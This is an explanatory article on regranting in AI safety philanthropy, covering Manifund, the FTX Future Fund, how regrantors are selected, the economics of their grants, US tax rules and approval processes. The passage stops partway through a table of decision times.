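# Regranting programs in AI safety philanthropy

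## What regranting is and how it reached AI safety

Regranting is a form of charitable giving in which a donor hands a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund. Regrantors usually do this alongside another job. A host organization holds the money, approves the regrantor's recommendations and pays the grantees. Several programs in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, have worked this way since the early 2020s. They aim mostly to fund individual researchers and young organizations, and they give out far less money than the field's large foundations.

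Manifund, a funding platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, described regranting at its launch as a model in which regrantors pursue the original donor's objectives. In practice, its regrantors were loosely tied to those objectives, because Manifund chose people who prioritized global catastrophic risks but let them support any cause.

### One grant and its four parties

In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor with a background in economics and AI research, gave $7,200 through Manifund for five weeks of work by Robert Long, a philosopher. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that count morally. Manifund (2026) listed the grant among its best while raising money for a later program, so the grant illustrates the procedure better than it does typical results.

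An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million for Manifund's first round, and funders from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where a dollar does the most good, added smaller sums. Manifund let donors divide their money among regrantors they chose and raise the budgets of those who did well.

Manifund was the host, and Manifold for Charity, a registered US charity, received the donations on its behalf. The first entry on Becker's account page is a $50,000 deposit. A regrantor can only pass such a budget on to projects and cannot withdraw it for personal use. Long's grant was the third Becker made from this budget.

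Becker learned of the opportunity through a conversation. Long had ideas for experiments on AI consciousness that required access to the most advanced models. He had professional contacts at the companies that build them but was unsure whether to ask. Becker found this preposterous and had been nudging him towards the experiments for months. In the public application that followed, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to write a research strategy and spend more time on empirical projects. The grant would pay for time he would otherwise have spent on journalists, podcasts and applications for jobs and funding.

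Becker based the sum on those hours. He estimated 20 hours a week for five weeks, rounded the total of 100 up to 120 to allow for expenses and underestimation, and paid $60 an hour. He left the funding goal on the page at $12,000 in case others wanted to cover the rest of Long's time. In his public explanation, he also expressed reservations because the subject was far outside his expertise and he was relying on Long's judgment. He disclosed that he had come across the project because the two had shared a house for a couple of months earlier that year.

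After a regrantor decided to make a grant, Manifund's staff screened it for legitimacy, legality and fit with the charity's mission, then credited the grantee's account, from which the grantee could withdraw the money. Manifund reserves the right to veto any grant, though it expects to defer to its regrantors in most cases. Five smaller gifts from other users, the largest $2,700, brought Long's total to $12,020, of which he withdrew $10,000.

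### Where regranting stops

A grant counts as regranting if the person who made it could approve it alone and the money came from other people. The grant Becker made meets both conditions.

A committee fund fails on the first point because its members decide together. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety work from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, decided by vote. In a comment on Manifund's launch announcement, someone who had served on the fund explained that members scored each proposal and funded those whose average score reached a certain level. A proposal that one member strongly favored could not get funded if the others scored it low.

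When a foundation holds an open call, its employees decide which proposals to fund, following the foundation's priorities. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), finds most of its grants through its own research but also invites proposals on some subjects. It aims to decide on proposals for training programs, events and similar work within three months, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

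Funds with a single full-time manager are harder to distinguish from regranting programs, because the manager may well decide alone how to spend other people's money. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and has a staff of about one. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, has one full-time head and two part-time advisers. Donors to such a fund back one pool and one professional, whereas a regranting host divides money among a group of part-timers and can increase one budget without changing the others. The distinction is not always clear, since Zhang's fund paid out $1.75 million in 2025 through an account at Manifund, the same host that regrantors use.

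Evaluators in the S-Process are not regrantors either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn finances, developed this method to combine several people's valuations into one allocation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as an evaluator, described the process in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026). Each participant draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much an additional dollar to that applicant is worth at each level of funding. The participants then take turns giving to the applicant for whom their curves show the next dollar is worth most. Funders choose whose valuations to follow, so no evaluator can commit money alone. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) also distinguishes the two roles, on the ground that regrantors have more discretion and autonomy than evaluators.

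In 2026 Manifund also extended the term by inviting "self-funded regrantors", people with at least $50,000 of their own to give away. In *Why self fund your regranting*, it offers them fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and passes on money for a project that has no charitable status. Manifund also gets the grant agreements signed and sends the transfers. Because the donor and the regrantor are the same person, nobody delegates the grant decisions, and the arrangement is closer to ordinary giving with a payment service. Some writers use "regrant" even more broadly. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) applies it to organizations that raise money and pass it on.

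### The case for giving individuals a budget

Large funders can miss projects that are small, new or strange, and they can be slow to answer the ones they do see. The FTX Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said it was trying regranting because large funders "aren't always aware of the best opportunities". Manifund (2025) reported that Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000, which is more than 25 times the cost of Long's five weeks. Evaluators' time is also limited. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds but still could not seriously investigate every promising application. One applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) complained of having applied in late April and sent two emails over four months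 without a reply. The fund apologized, though a single complaint does not establish how long applicants usually waited.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Anyone well placed in a field knows of a few good opportunities, while a professional who has already funded the obvious ones must choose among weaker candidates. The claim is plausible for a regrantor's best ideas, but only if the regrantor has such ideas and the time to act on them. The commenter who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund doubted this in 2023 and warned that regrantors might not spend their budgets, because attracting good applicants is hard work. Chen replied that grantmaking had so far gone more slowly than he expected. Becker, by contrast, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as joel_bkr that he would feel comfortable allocating about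 $1 million part-time, and that he would have put another $150,000 into his existing grants without further thought.

Much of this reasoning rests on hits-based giving, the practice of funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few successes will justify the whole portfolio. If a donor makes ten grants of $10,000 and nine achieve nothing, but the tenth produces something worth $500,000, the donor has still done well. Manifund connects this approach to solo decisions, arguing that a regrantor who answers personally for a grant can make a speculative bet and avoid the problems of review by committee. When a committee averages its scores, a proposal that one judge thinks brilliant and four think poor will lose to one that all five think fairly good, even if the first has the better chance of an exceptional result. Averaging also stops bad ideas that have one enthusiastic backer, a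 protection that regranting lacks.

Hits-based giving makes a program harder to judge. Supporters of this approach expect most grants to fail, so a list of failures is weak evidence against the program. For a list of successes to count in its favor, the list must come with the total spent and an estimate of what each grant changed.

That last quantity is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. A grant to an excellent project has none if another funder would have paid the same sum at the same time. Long had entered "None" under other funding on Manifund's application form, but this did not settle the question for Becker, who thought that Long did not, in some sense, need the money. Becker divided Long's working time into four parts: an empirical paper with the AI researcher Ethan Perez, a paper with the philosopher Jeff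 Sebo, media requests, and the search for jobs and funding. Long would have worked on the two papers anyway. The media requests and the search took a bit less than half of his time, and the grant could turn only those hours into additional research. Becker counted them before he named a sum because his $7,200 was meant to pay for that change.

Programs have built the same reasoning into their rules. The FTX Future Fund told regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported routinely. Manifund steers its regrantors away from organizations that have raised more than $1 million, since Coefficient Giving probably knows about those. When a regrantor funds something that a large foundation would have covered, the grant in effect frees up the foundation's money for other uses.

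### From Fast Grants to Lightcone Commons

Manifund names three models for its program: the Future Fund's regrants, Fast Grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants. Fast Grants came from outside AI safety and began in 2020 to get money quickly to COVID-19 research. Speculation Grants are quick grants that individual budget-holders make outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's regular rounds.

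The Future Fund announced its program in February 2022 with a first cohort of 21 regrantors. Most budgets ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. The fund described the program as an experiment and kept the regrantors' names private. The fund shut down when FTX collapsed that November.

Manifund adopted the model in 2023, crediting the Future Fund with pioneering it. It started with 14 regrantors and about $2 million to distribute over six months. It changed the model by letting anyone add money to a regrantor's budget and by publishing every grant on its site with the regrantor's name and reasons. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round with a fast track where a single person could decide on a grant, opened the same year. Manifund has run a regranting program every year since, and in 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

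In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs S-Process rounds for many funders at once. It also gives some invited people a budget to make immediate grants on their own authority, so it includes a regranting program within a larger evaluation round.

### How large regranting is

Manifund produced the most convenient comparison of funders, and is one of the funders compared. It compiled the figures from public databases, funders' statements and its own estimates.

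| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $64 million |
| Manifund, all programs | $6 million | 144 projects | $8 million |

These numbers are rough. Coefficient Giving's total combines two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks, and leaves out unpublished grants. Coefficient itself put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. Some money may also appear in two rows, when one funder pays through another.

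Regranting in the strict sense is smaller than the totals in the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million includes money allocated through its evaluators' rounds, and Manifund's $6 million includes direct gifts from donors who chose projects themselves. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the regrantors' share at $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle, which ran into the second quarter of 2026. That is about 0.5% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. Manifund's figures work out to about $41,000 per project, and Coefficient Giving's to about $1.8 million per grant.

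## How regrantors are chosen and how much they get

The host of a regranting program lets individuals pick the projects, so its own main decision is whom to trust and with how much money. Manifund called this the most important choice it and its donors face. Hosts have invited people they knew, taken public applications and let donors name regrantors. The Future Fund also made part of the decision at random.

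| Program | Regrantors | Starting pot |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | 21 at first, later more than 100 | $100,000 to a few million dollars |
| Manifund, 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 10 at first, 13 in all | $100,000 or more |
| Manifund, 2026 (larger plan) | 15 proven regrantors and 20 more | $200,000 for the proven, $50,000 for the rest |

### Invitations, public forms and chance

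The FTX Future Fund invited its first 21 regrantors and opened two public forms, one for people who wanted a budget and one for people who wanted to recommend somebody else. It was looking for people with "great grant ideas that we're likely to miss". It leaned towards those who had no easy access to money and those who would learn from the work, and it warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would not get a budget. The preference for people without easy access to money makes sense because a budget makes more difference to someone whose ideas would not otherwise reach a funder than to a well-connected person, who can usually take a good idea to a foundation.

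Regrantors had to come up with every grant themselves and handle all communication with grantees, so the fund also wanted judgment about people, varied networks and entrepreneurial drive. It paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded.

In April 2022 the program grew to more than 100 regrantors. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund also took on more than 50 "grant recommenders". Recommenders proposed grants through a short form, and staff gave their proposals some deference, but recommenders had no budgets of their own. They could promise a researcher only a recommendation, whereas regrantors could say that funding was very likely.

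The fund assigned people to programs partly at random. Beckstead and colleagues wanted to try several versions, and they said randomizing also helped avoid quarrels over who got in and how much each person received. It could also have shown the effect of having a budget, if regrantors and recommenders were alike at the start and the quality of their grants later differed. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the update, compared this with the way economists use the random assignment of judges to cases. He added that the fund would have to assess projects a few years later, including those it had turned down. The June update gave totals for the regrantors' grants but didn't compare them with the recommenders', and the fund shut down five months later.

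The fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial. It first announced a minimum budget of $250,000 per regrantor, but lowered this to $100,000 as the program grew. More budgets were near the bottom of the range than the top. Split evenly among 100 people, the money would have come to about $1 million each, so a few large budgets probably accounted for much of it.

### Donors' nominees and the host's own choices

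In 2023, Manifund's anonymous donor nominated the regrantors who received $400,000, and its staff chose those who received $50,000, as Chen explained in the discussion of Manifund's launch. Chen and his colleague Rachel Weinberg also gave themselves $50,000 each so that they would use the site as regrantors do. Chen had told the main donor about this in advance. An anonymous commenter found it suspicious because Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was Chen's partner (they had married the month before). Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker and said that she had not wanted the role at first. But she defended the decision because making real grants had already led her to improve the site's forms and project pages. Other commenters accepted the purpose but thought that $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough.

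Chen's broader reason for choosing inexperienced people was that a senior grantmaker who finds a good project can probably get it funded anyway, while a newcomer needs a regranting budget to fund one and build a public record. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund did not pay its 2023 regrantors. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives, and he postponed a decision on pay.

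Candidates soon outnumbered the available regranting budgets. Fifteen people applied in the first week, and Manifund accepted two and shortlisted four (Chen 2023, *what we're funding (week 1)*). Manifund reported a waitlist of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week in its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, submitted to the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

In July 2023 Chen also asked Lightspeed Grants for $500,000 to give budgets to 5 to 20 "offbeat individuals". He had already raised about $2 million for the first cohort, but he wanted money with fewer expectations attached so that he could pick people who were less established or had no connection to effective altruism. About $300,000 would go to new regrantors, or $60,000 each for 5 people and $15,000 each for 20. Another $150,000 would go to top-ups for good regrantors and $50,000 to operations. Chen thought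 that finding three or four people who later became full-time grantmakers elsewhere might justify the whole program. He also hoped to move roughly $10 million by the end of the year. By July 2026, Manifund's regrantors had given $5.1 million in total.

By 2025 Manifund had written down its criteria for choosing regrantors. When it announced ten regrantors, having raised $2.25 million, it said it looked for a record of being "early and right" about projects and people, as a startup investor would. It wanted regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work. It also tried to choose them from different cities, subjects and kinds of organization, including rival AI companies, so that one of them would hear about a project wherever it started.

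The remaining criterion was that regrantors lack easy access to other funding, for the reason the Future Fund had given. Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview Philanthropy. He could use a Manifund pot for grants below Longview's usual minimum and for projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Such a pot lets its holder act on what he already knows, even if his employer knows it too.

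### Taste, dealflow and hustle

For 2026, Manifund reduced the criteria to "taste, dealflow, and hustle" and asked that regrantors have at least one, preferably more. Taste is good judgment about people and projects. Dealflow is the supply of fundable projects a grantmaker hears about, and hustle is the energy to create opportunities and follow up with grantees. Manifund then published the names of 34 people it would like to appoint, grouped by what each could bring.

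| Group | People | Manifund's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Manifund regrantors | 8 | Their past grants looked good |
| Others with good track records | 4 | They made good calls elsewhere |
| AI laboratory employees | 6 | They have context and expertise that outsiders lack |
| Investors | 2 | Investing and grantmaking take similar skills |
| Founders and successful grantees | 4 | They recognize good founders and know promising people |
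| Policy and advocacy | 5 | Past grants went more to technical work |
| People with interesting networks | 1 | They reach other fields, countries or age groups |
| People with distinctive views on AI | 4 | They may see what others overlook |

The groups overlap. Becker, for example, was one of the earlier regrantors but now works at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Manifund had mostly avoided existing grantmakers in 2025, but it now hoped to invite some from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures, another large funder, because they also come across grants too small or too odd for their employers. It still preferred people without other ways to give, and few of its candidates were also evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

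Manifund wanted to give each of these 34 people $50,000 if it raised $2 million, for a total of $1.7 million. In its fundraising announcement, it instead described using the $2 million to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each, with top-ups for those who made exciting grants. Having more regrantors would bring in more people's views, but each could make only a few small grants, whereas a regrantor with $100,000 could fund a project properly.

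The larger plan combined the two, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors ($3 million) and $50,000 each for 20 more people ($1 million). Three quarters of the money in the initial pots would therefore go to people with a track record. Manifund did not assign the remaining $1 million of its $5 million target. Top-ups are the obvious use, though $250,000 would go to Manifund's running costs if the 5% it asks donors to add for them came out of the target.

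Both documents describe plans. The 34 people named are those Manifund wanted, and it had not necessarily appointed them. Many had said yes, but Manifund did not yet know whether many of the others were interested. It had also set a target without reporting how much donors had pledged.

### Regrantors who bring their own money

Seven of the people on the list, including Becker, work at AI laboratories, and Manifund wanted such people to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Manifund thought many of its best regrantors had been laboratory employees, who in earlier years had good judgment about grants but little money to spend because much of their wealth was in company shares. Sales of those shares were about to give them more to spend. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, as Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026).

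A self-funded regrantor provides all the money they regrant. Manifund argued that this is more useful than donating directly because many good grants go to individuals rather than charities, such as independent researchers or people changing careers. Wealthy donors often keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend gifts, and most such accounts pay only established charities. Without a host such as Manifund, each grantee would have to find a charity willing to act as fiscal sponsor.

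Manifund can also arrange loans and investments, and it generally returns the proceeds to the regrantor's account for the next grant. JueYan Zhang's fund lent $400,000 through Manifund to Ink & Switch, a software research group. Self-funded regrantors also see the proposals that arrive through the site and other regrantors' reasons for their grants. But they qualify by supplying money, which doesn't show whether they can pick good grants or hear about promising opportunities. Regrantors who work at AI labs also have conflicts of interest.

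Manifund tried out the arrangement with the AI researcher Leo Gao, who messaged Chen for help with the logistics of "microgranting" and launched his program the same day. Each grant is $10,000, and people can apply at any time through an online document, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Gao mainly funds alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but he considers anything that interests him. He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund and said he did not want incremental academic work.

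He had made ten grants totaling $100,000 when Manifund described the program. A fixed amount saves the kind of calculation Becker made for Long, but it gives the same sum to a project that needs $4,000 and one that needs $40,000. The pilot showed that a busy researcher can start giving quickly when someone else handles the payments, but it didn't show whether the ten grants were good.

### Does a first $100,000 beat a last $100,000?

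Manifund's claim about first and last grants compares the average value of grants from a part-time grantmaker's small budget with the value of the weakest grants from a professional's large one. A grantmaker's "bar" is the value per dollar of the weakest grant they would still make. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice for a new grantmaker, gives numbers for this comparison. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to a newly found one worth ten times as much gains $9 million of value, while moving it to a project worth 1.5 times the bar gains $500,000.

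By this reasoning, one exceptional grant can raise the average value of a whole pot, especially a small one. If Becker's $7,200 grant to Long were worth ten times the professional's bar and everything else he funded were exactly at the bar, a $50,000 pot would average 2.3 times the bar, a $100,000 pot 1.6 times, and a $400,000 pot 1.2 times. The multiple of ten is invented, but the average would fall as the pot grows for any regrantor with one outstanding idea and many ordinary ones.

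The claim is true only if the professional's grants get worse as the professional gives out more money, the regrantor knows of good projects that the professional does not, and the regrantor has enough time to act on them. Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, an account of his first months with a $50,000 pot in 2023, is relevant to all three conditions. It is one person's view of his own work, but he is unusually frank about what he got wrong.

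According to Manifund's comparison of funders, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, or over 600 portions of $100,000. If its staff fund the best projects first, the 600th portion should do a good deal less good than the first. The decline is less steep because AI safety is growing quickly and new projects keep appearing. Also, a funder that rarely considers grants below $200,000 has passed over most small projects from the start, not run out of good ones. Part-time regrantors may therefore have an advantage more because they make small grants than because professional grantmakers have already funded their best options.

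Becker expected returns to diminish faster for regrantors than for organizations, because one person hears about fewer projects. In the discussion below Becker's post, Chen replied that most regrantors with $50,000 could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, since many good opportunities cost more than a small budget can cover. Becker was somewhat skeptical that other regrantors had that many productive grants to make. He said his own returns fell sharply at about $10,000, though he thought his later grants were still good enough to fund.

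Becker's own figures partly support Chen. He had passed up more than $200,000 in grants because each was over $50,000. Those grants, his existing pot and the extra $150,000 he would have given to the same grantees came to more than $400,000 in five months. But he distinguished his private information from his taste. He had known from the first day that he wanted to fund Long. After that grant, he wrote, backing him became a bet on his taste, which seemed less exciting to him. Anyone with good judgment, including a professional, can supply taste.

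The argument from first grants does not apply to the second $100,000 of each $200,000 pot in the 2026 plan. A proven regrantor might find new opportunities each year, but the case for the larger pots depends on a record of good judgment.

**Independent knowledge.** Becker made eight grants worth $51,000. He had expected his unusually large professional network to give him an edge, and he thought he had become good at selecting people while running a fellowship program. Only one grant, $10,000 to Greg Sadler's organization GAP, came from asking that network for recommendations, and the person who recommended Sadler had already given Sadler a regrant. Only the grant to Long came from private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway. These two grants account for about a third of his money.

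He offered several explanations. In-person conversations probably mattered more than the size of a network, and 2023 had been an unusually isolated year for him. People did not bring him ideas for new organizations, because part of $50,000 was not enough to start one. The people he asked for recommendations did not usually look for new opportunities or come up with them.

Becker reached people whom an ordinary funder would have missed. Long, Zhonghao He and Alexa Pan asked for money only because of him, and their grants totaled $10,450. He was also the first donor to nearly all his projects, most of which later received significant funding from others. He took that as a sign of good judgment, but it could equally mean that some of the projects would have found money without him.

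Manifund's later grants raise the same doubt on a larger scale. In the 2025 cycle, five projects with at least three regrantors each received a total of about $790,000, close to 40% of everything the regrantors gave, according to Manifund's public record. The largest amount, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. One of the five, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, had asked Forethought to apply. The four who joined him may have had good reasons, but they were no longer drawing on knowledge that only they had.

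Chen guessed that Becker had spent 64 hours on regranting, allowing six for each grant he made and one for each of the 16 he only investigated. Becker had spent extra time because he enjoyed the work and wanted the practice, and he estimated that the same process would otherwise have taken him 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85. Over five months, that is nearly 12 hours a month, more than twice what Manifund asks for. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that passes through them, according to thezvi. At that rate, Becker would have earned about $17 an hour on his $51,000.

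At Becker's 2023 pace, a regrantor who works five hours a month, or 60 hours a year, can give away about $50,000. A regrantor with $200,000 and the same hours must make larger grants. Becker did this in the 2025 cycle, when he gave roughly $350,000 to six projects, an average of $58,000 each, compared with about $6,400 per grant in 2023. Nearly half went to Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney. He wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his assessment of it, so he saved time partly by relying on what they knew.

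Some regrantors don't find the time to make grants. More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made none by June 2022. Three of the ten people Manifund announced for 2025 have no grants in its public index for that cycle, though they may have stepped aside for reasons unrelated to time. Manifund's 2025 program still spent $2.0 million of its $2.1 million, so the more active regrantors made up the difference.

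On this evidence, the claim is believable for a regrantor who already knows of a neglected project and can fund it with a few thousand dollars. The claim is weaker for regrantors with larger budgets, because they rely more on judgment and on colleagues, which a foundation's staff can also do.

### Whether selection keeps the money in one network

A host that picks regrantors by reputation picks people it has heard of, and they in turn fund people they have heard of. A commenter named Gideon raised this problem at Manifund's 2023 launch. As far as he could tell, the cohort had nobody from Africa or Latin America and left out much of Asia. He also asked for more women, more people from the humanities and social sciences, and perhaps a regrantor skeptical of the program's own priorities. He saw regranting's main advantage as exploring funding opportunities, and worried that regrantors with similar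 contacts would look in the same places.

One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America but that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought a program should look for differences in what people know and how they think about the problem. His reply weakens the case for measuring diversity by the number of countries represented, but it supports Gideon's larger point, since a regrantor abroad who relies on the same contacts finds the same projects. Weinberg and Chen conceded that the cohort leaned heavily towards the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they themselves lived, and asked for candidates from elsewhere.

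Three years later, regrantors still came largely from the same network. Of the 34 people on Manifund's list for 2026, 15 had already been its regrantors and four more had received early funding through it. Another, Avital Balwit of Anthropic, had worked for the Future Fund. Manifund's group meant to bring in new networks had only one member, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research center that also employs Weinberg. Manifund acknowledged that it needed more such people.

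Manifund partly intends this result, because it wants people who have made good funding decisions to receive more money. Past grants are better evidence of judgment than a promising application, and the host can check them. But people need a regranting budget before they can build such a record, so the first selection influences later ones. Former grantees have also become regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

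A host cannot simply remove personal connections, because they also supply the knowledge that makes regranting worthwhile. Becker, for example, knew about Long's situation because the two had shared a house. A host can instead give pots to people who know different people than the existing group does, which was Chen's aim when he applied to Lightspeed. The $50,000 pots in the 2026 plan would be a cheap way to try this, provided they do not mostly go to people Manifund already knows.

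Open applications do less than one might expect to reach people outside a funder's network. The Future Fund advertised an open call widely in early 2022 and funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications it received in three weeks. Most of the applications that interested staff came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community, which Beckstead and colleagues described as worse than expected. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop a proposal.

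Manifund's site lets anyone post a project at any time, which avoids that problem. Manifund recounted that Neuronpedia, now a widely used tool for studying the inner workings of AI models, began there as a $2,500 proposal that regrantors noticed. Becker nevertheless guessed that regrantors had first heard of most of the funded projects elsewhere.

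## Approval and payment: what is checked and how long it takes

A host usually first sees a grant after a regrantor has decided to make it. Staff at the Future Fund and Manifund then looked for reasons to stop the grant and paid it if they found none.

### From recommendation to payment

In 2022 a Future Fund regrantor found a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Beckstead and colleagues reported that the regrantor recommended a grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity over a pending offer from a law firm. The grant was $175,000.

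The regrantor could promise Leach very little on their own. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022), published at the program's launch, states that regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund. They submitted recommendations, which staff screened mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest, and fit with the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict.

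*Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) described the steps in more detail, because some people thought the fund approved grants with hardly any review. A staff member checked each recommendation for red flags, and staff discussed any that needed closer attention in dedicated chat channels. They considered legal trouble, bad publicity, interference with other effective altruist grantmakers, harm to the effective altruism community and any other harm the grant might do. Technical experts read the proposal when the subject required it. Another staff member then endorsed the grant, and an independent reviewer gave the final approval.

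The fund also used this sequence for its own staff's grants. For regrantors' grants, the reviewers focused on avoiding harm, and regrantors could ignore suggestions for improving the project. Staff usually finished the review within 72 hours. They had designed the core of the program in early January 2022 and spent much of the time before the full launch in April asking people what could go wrong. After criticism, they began to treat grants for building the effective altruism community as more sensitive.

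Manifund has fewer staff, equivalent to about two full-time people for all its programs. They screen each recommendation, as they did Becker's grant to Long. Manifund allows grants to registered charities and individuals, and sometimes to companies after further checks. It generally excludes political campaigns and lobbying, and applies a stricter standard when regrantors fund projects they are involved in. Manifund sends the money by bank transfer after the grantee signs a grant agreement.

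Neither host checks whether a project is the best use of the money. A regrantor can spend $20,000 on a project that the staff find mediocre, as long as it is legal, charitable and unlikely to hurt anyone. The Future Fund came closest to such a check with its reluctance to support routinely funded organizations, but a weak project with no other funder could easily pass.

Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, on their own judgment. The remaining 20%, where deferring to regrantors may have made a difference, was roughly $6 million of the $31 million that regrantors had given by mid-June 2022. This estimate shows little about the small grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million, so staff could have doubted every one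 of the small grants and still reported 80%.

### Why a regrantor only recommends

US tax law gives hosts another reason to keep the final decision. Manifund is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so it is exempt from income tax and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It can lose its exemption if it spends too much on non-charitable purposes.

Grants from one charity to another raise few difficulties. In a 1967 ruling, *Rev. Rul. 67-149*, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) held that an organization was itself tax-exempt when it only collected contributions, earned a little investment income and passed the money on to tax-exempt charities.

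Recipients without charitable status are a different matter. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity had given part of its money to organizations that were not exempt. The charity kept its own exemption because it met three conditions:

- It limited the money to specific projects that furthered its own charitable purposes.
- It retained "control and discretion" over how the recipients used the money.
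- It kept records showing that they had used it for those purposes.

This ruling concerns organizations, but a host that pays an independent researcher, who is not a charity either, has the same need to show what the money was for. The host must also retain discretion over its money, which it would lose if a regrantor could commit funds without its consent. Manifund therefore needs its right to veto grants, even if it almost never uses it. The public page for each grant gives Manifund some of the records it needs.

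A charity that merely passes money along can lose its tax exemption and its donors' tax deductions. In 2015 the IRS revoked one charity's exemption because more than an insubstantial part of its activities did not further exempt purposes. Donors could not deduct their gifts because the charity had acted as a conduit for a foreign organization, according to a summary of *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015).

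A host can keep the final say over grants and still refuse very few. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also generally didn't pay grants itself, but sent formal recommendations to partners such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which did their own legal checks and made the final decision. The partners paid more than 99.5% of over 3,500 recommended grants, and most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantee's request. Open Philanthropy still told applicants that it could not legally guarantee a grant before the partner approved it. A regrantor's offer is likewise not guaranteed until the host approves it, so a grantee can be fairly confident of the offer but should probably wait for that approval before resigning from a job.

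### Sponsorship, loans and investments

Fiscal sponsorship applies these rules to people who have no charity of their own. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to Manifund's charity for a regrantor to allocate, and the regrantor recommends $10,000 for an independent researcher. The donor can normally deduct the gift because it went to a charity. The charity decides that the research serves its purposes, signs an agreement with the researcher and pays.

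Manifund's 5% fee comes to $5,000 on a $100,000 pot. Payments take more work than they appear to. The writer Scott Alexander ran the first round of his ACX Grants program in 2021, called sending money "terrible", and had Manifund handle the payments in later rounds.

Manifund prefers loans and investments to grants when a regrantor wants to support a company, especially for amounts of $100,000 or more. It argues that a company that must repay a loan or answer to an investor will spend more carefully. Besides his loan to Ink & Switch, JueYan Zhang arranged investments in two companies, $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon. A member of the Ink & Switch team said the loan would let the team work without constantly managing its cash flow.

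Manifund generally returns investment proceeds to the regrantor's account, so a successful investment can fund more grants than the original sum would have. If the company fails, the money is gone, as it would be after a grant. Some companies may need a contract more than a loan, so Manifund also encourages purchase agreements, in which a donor promises to pay for a defined piece of work. For example, one donor offered $10,000 for three long essays from the magazine The New Critic.

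According to Manifund's bulletin on funders, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default give their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their AI policy grants might affect. Under Manifund's policy, by contrast, a regrantor cannot keep the gains personally but does get a larger budget when the company does well. This gives the regrantor some reason to favor companies that will make money over those that will do the most good.

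### How long a decision takes

The two regranting programs had some of the shortest stated times in AI safety funding. The times come from the funders or from Manifund's bulletin, whose entries were last updated on 1 November 2026.

| Program | Who decides | Stated time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrants, 2022 | Regrantor, then staff | Usually within 72 hours | Regrantor's recommendation | Approval |
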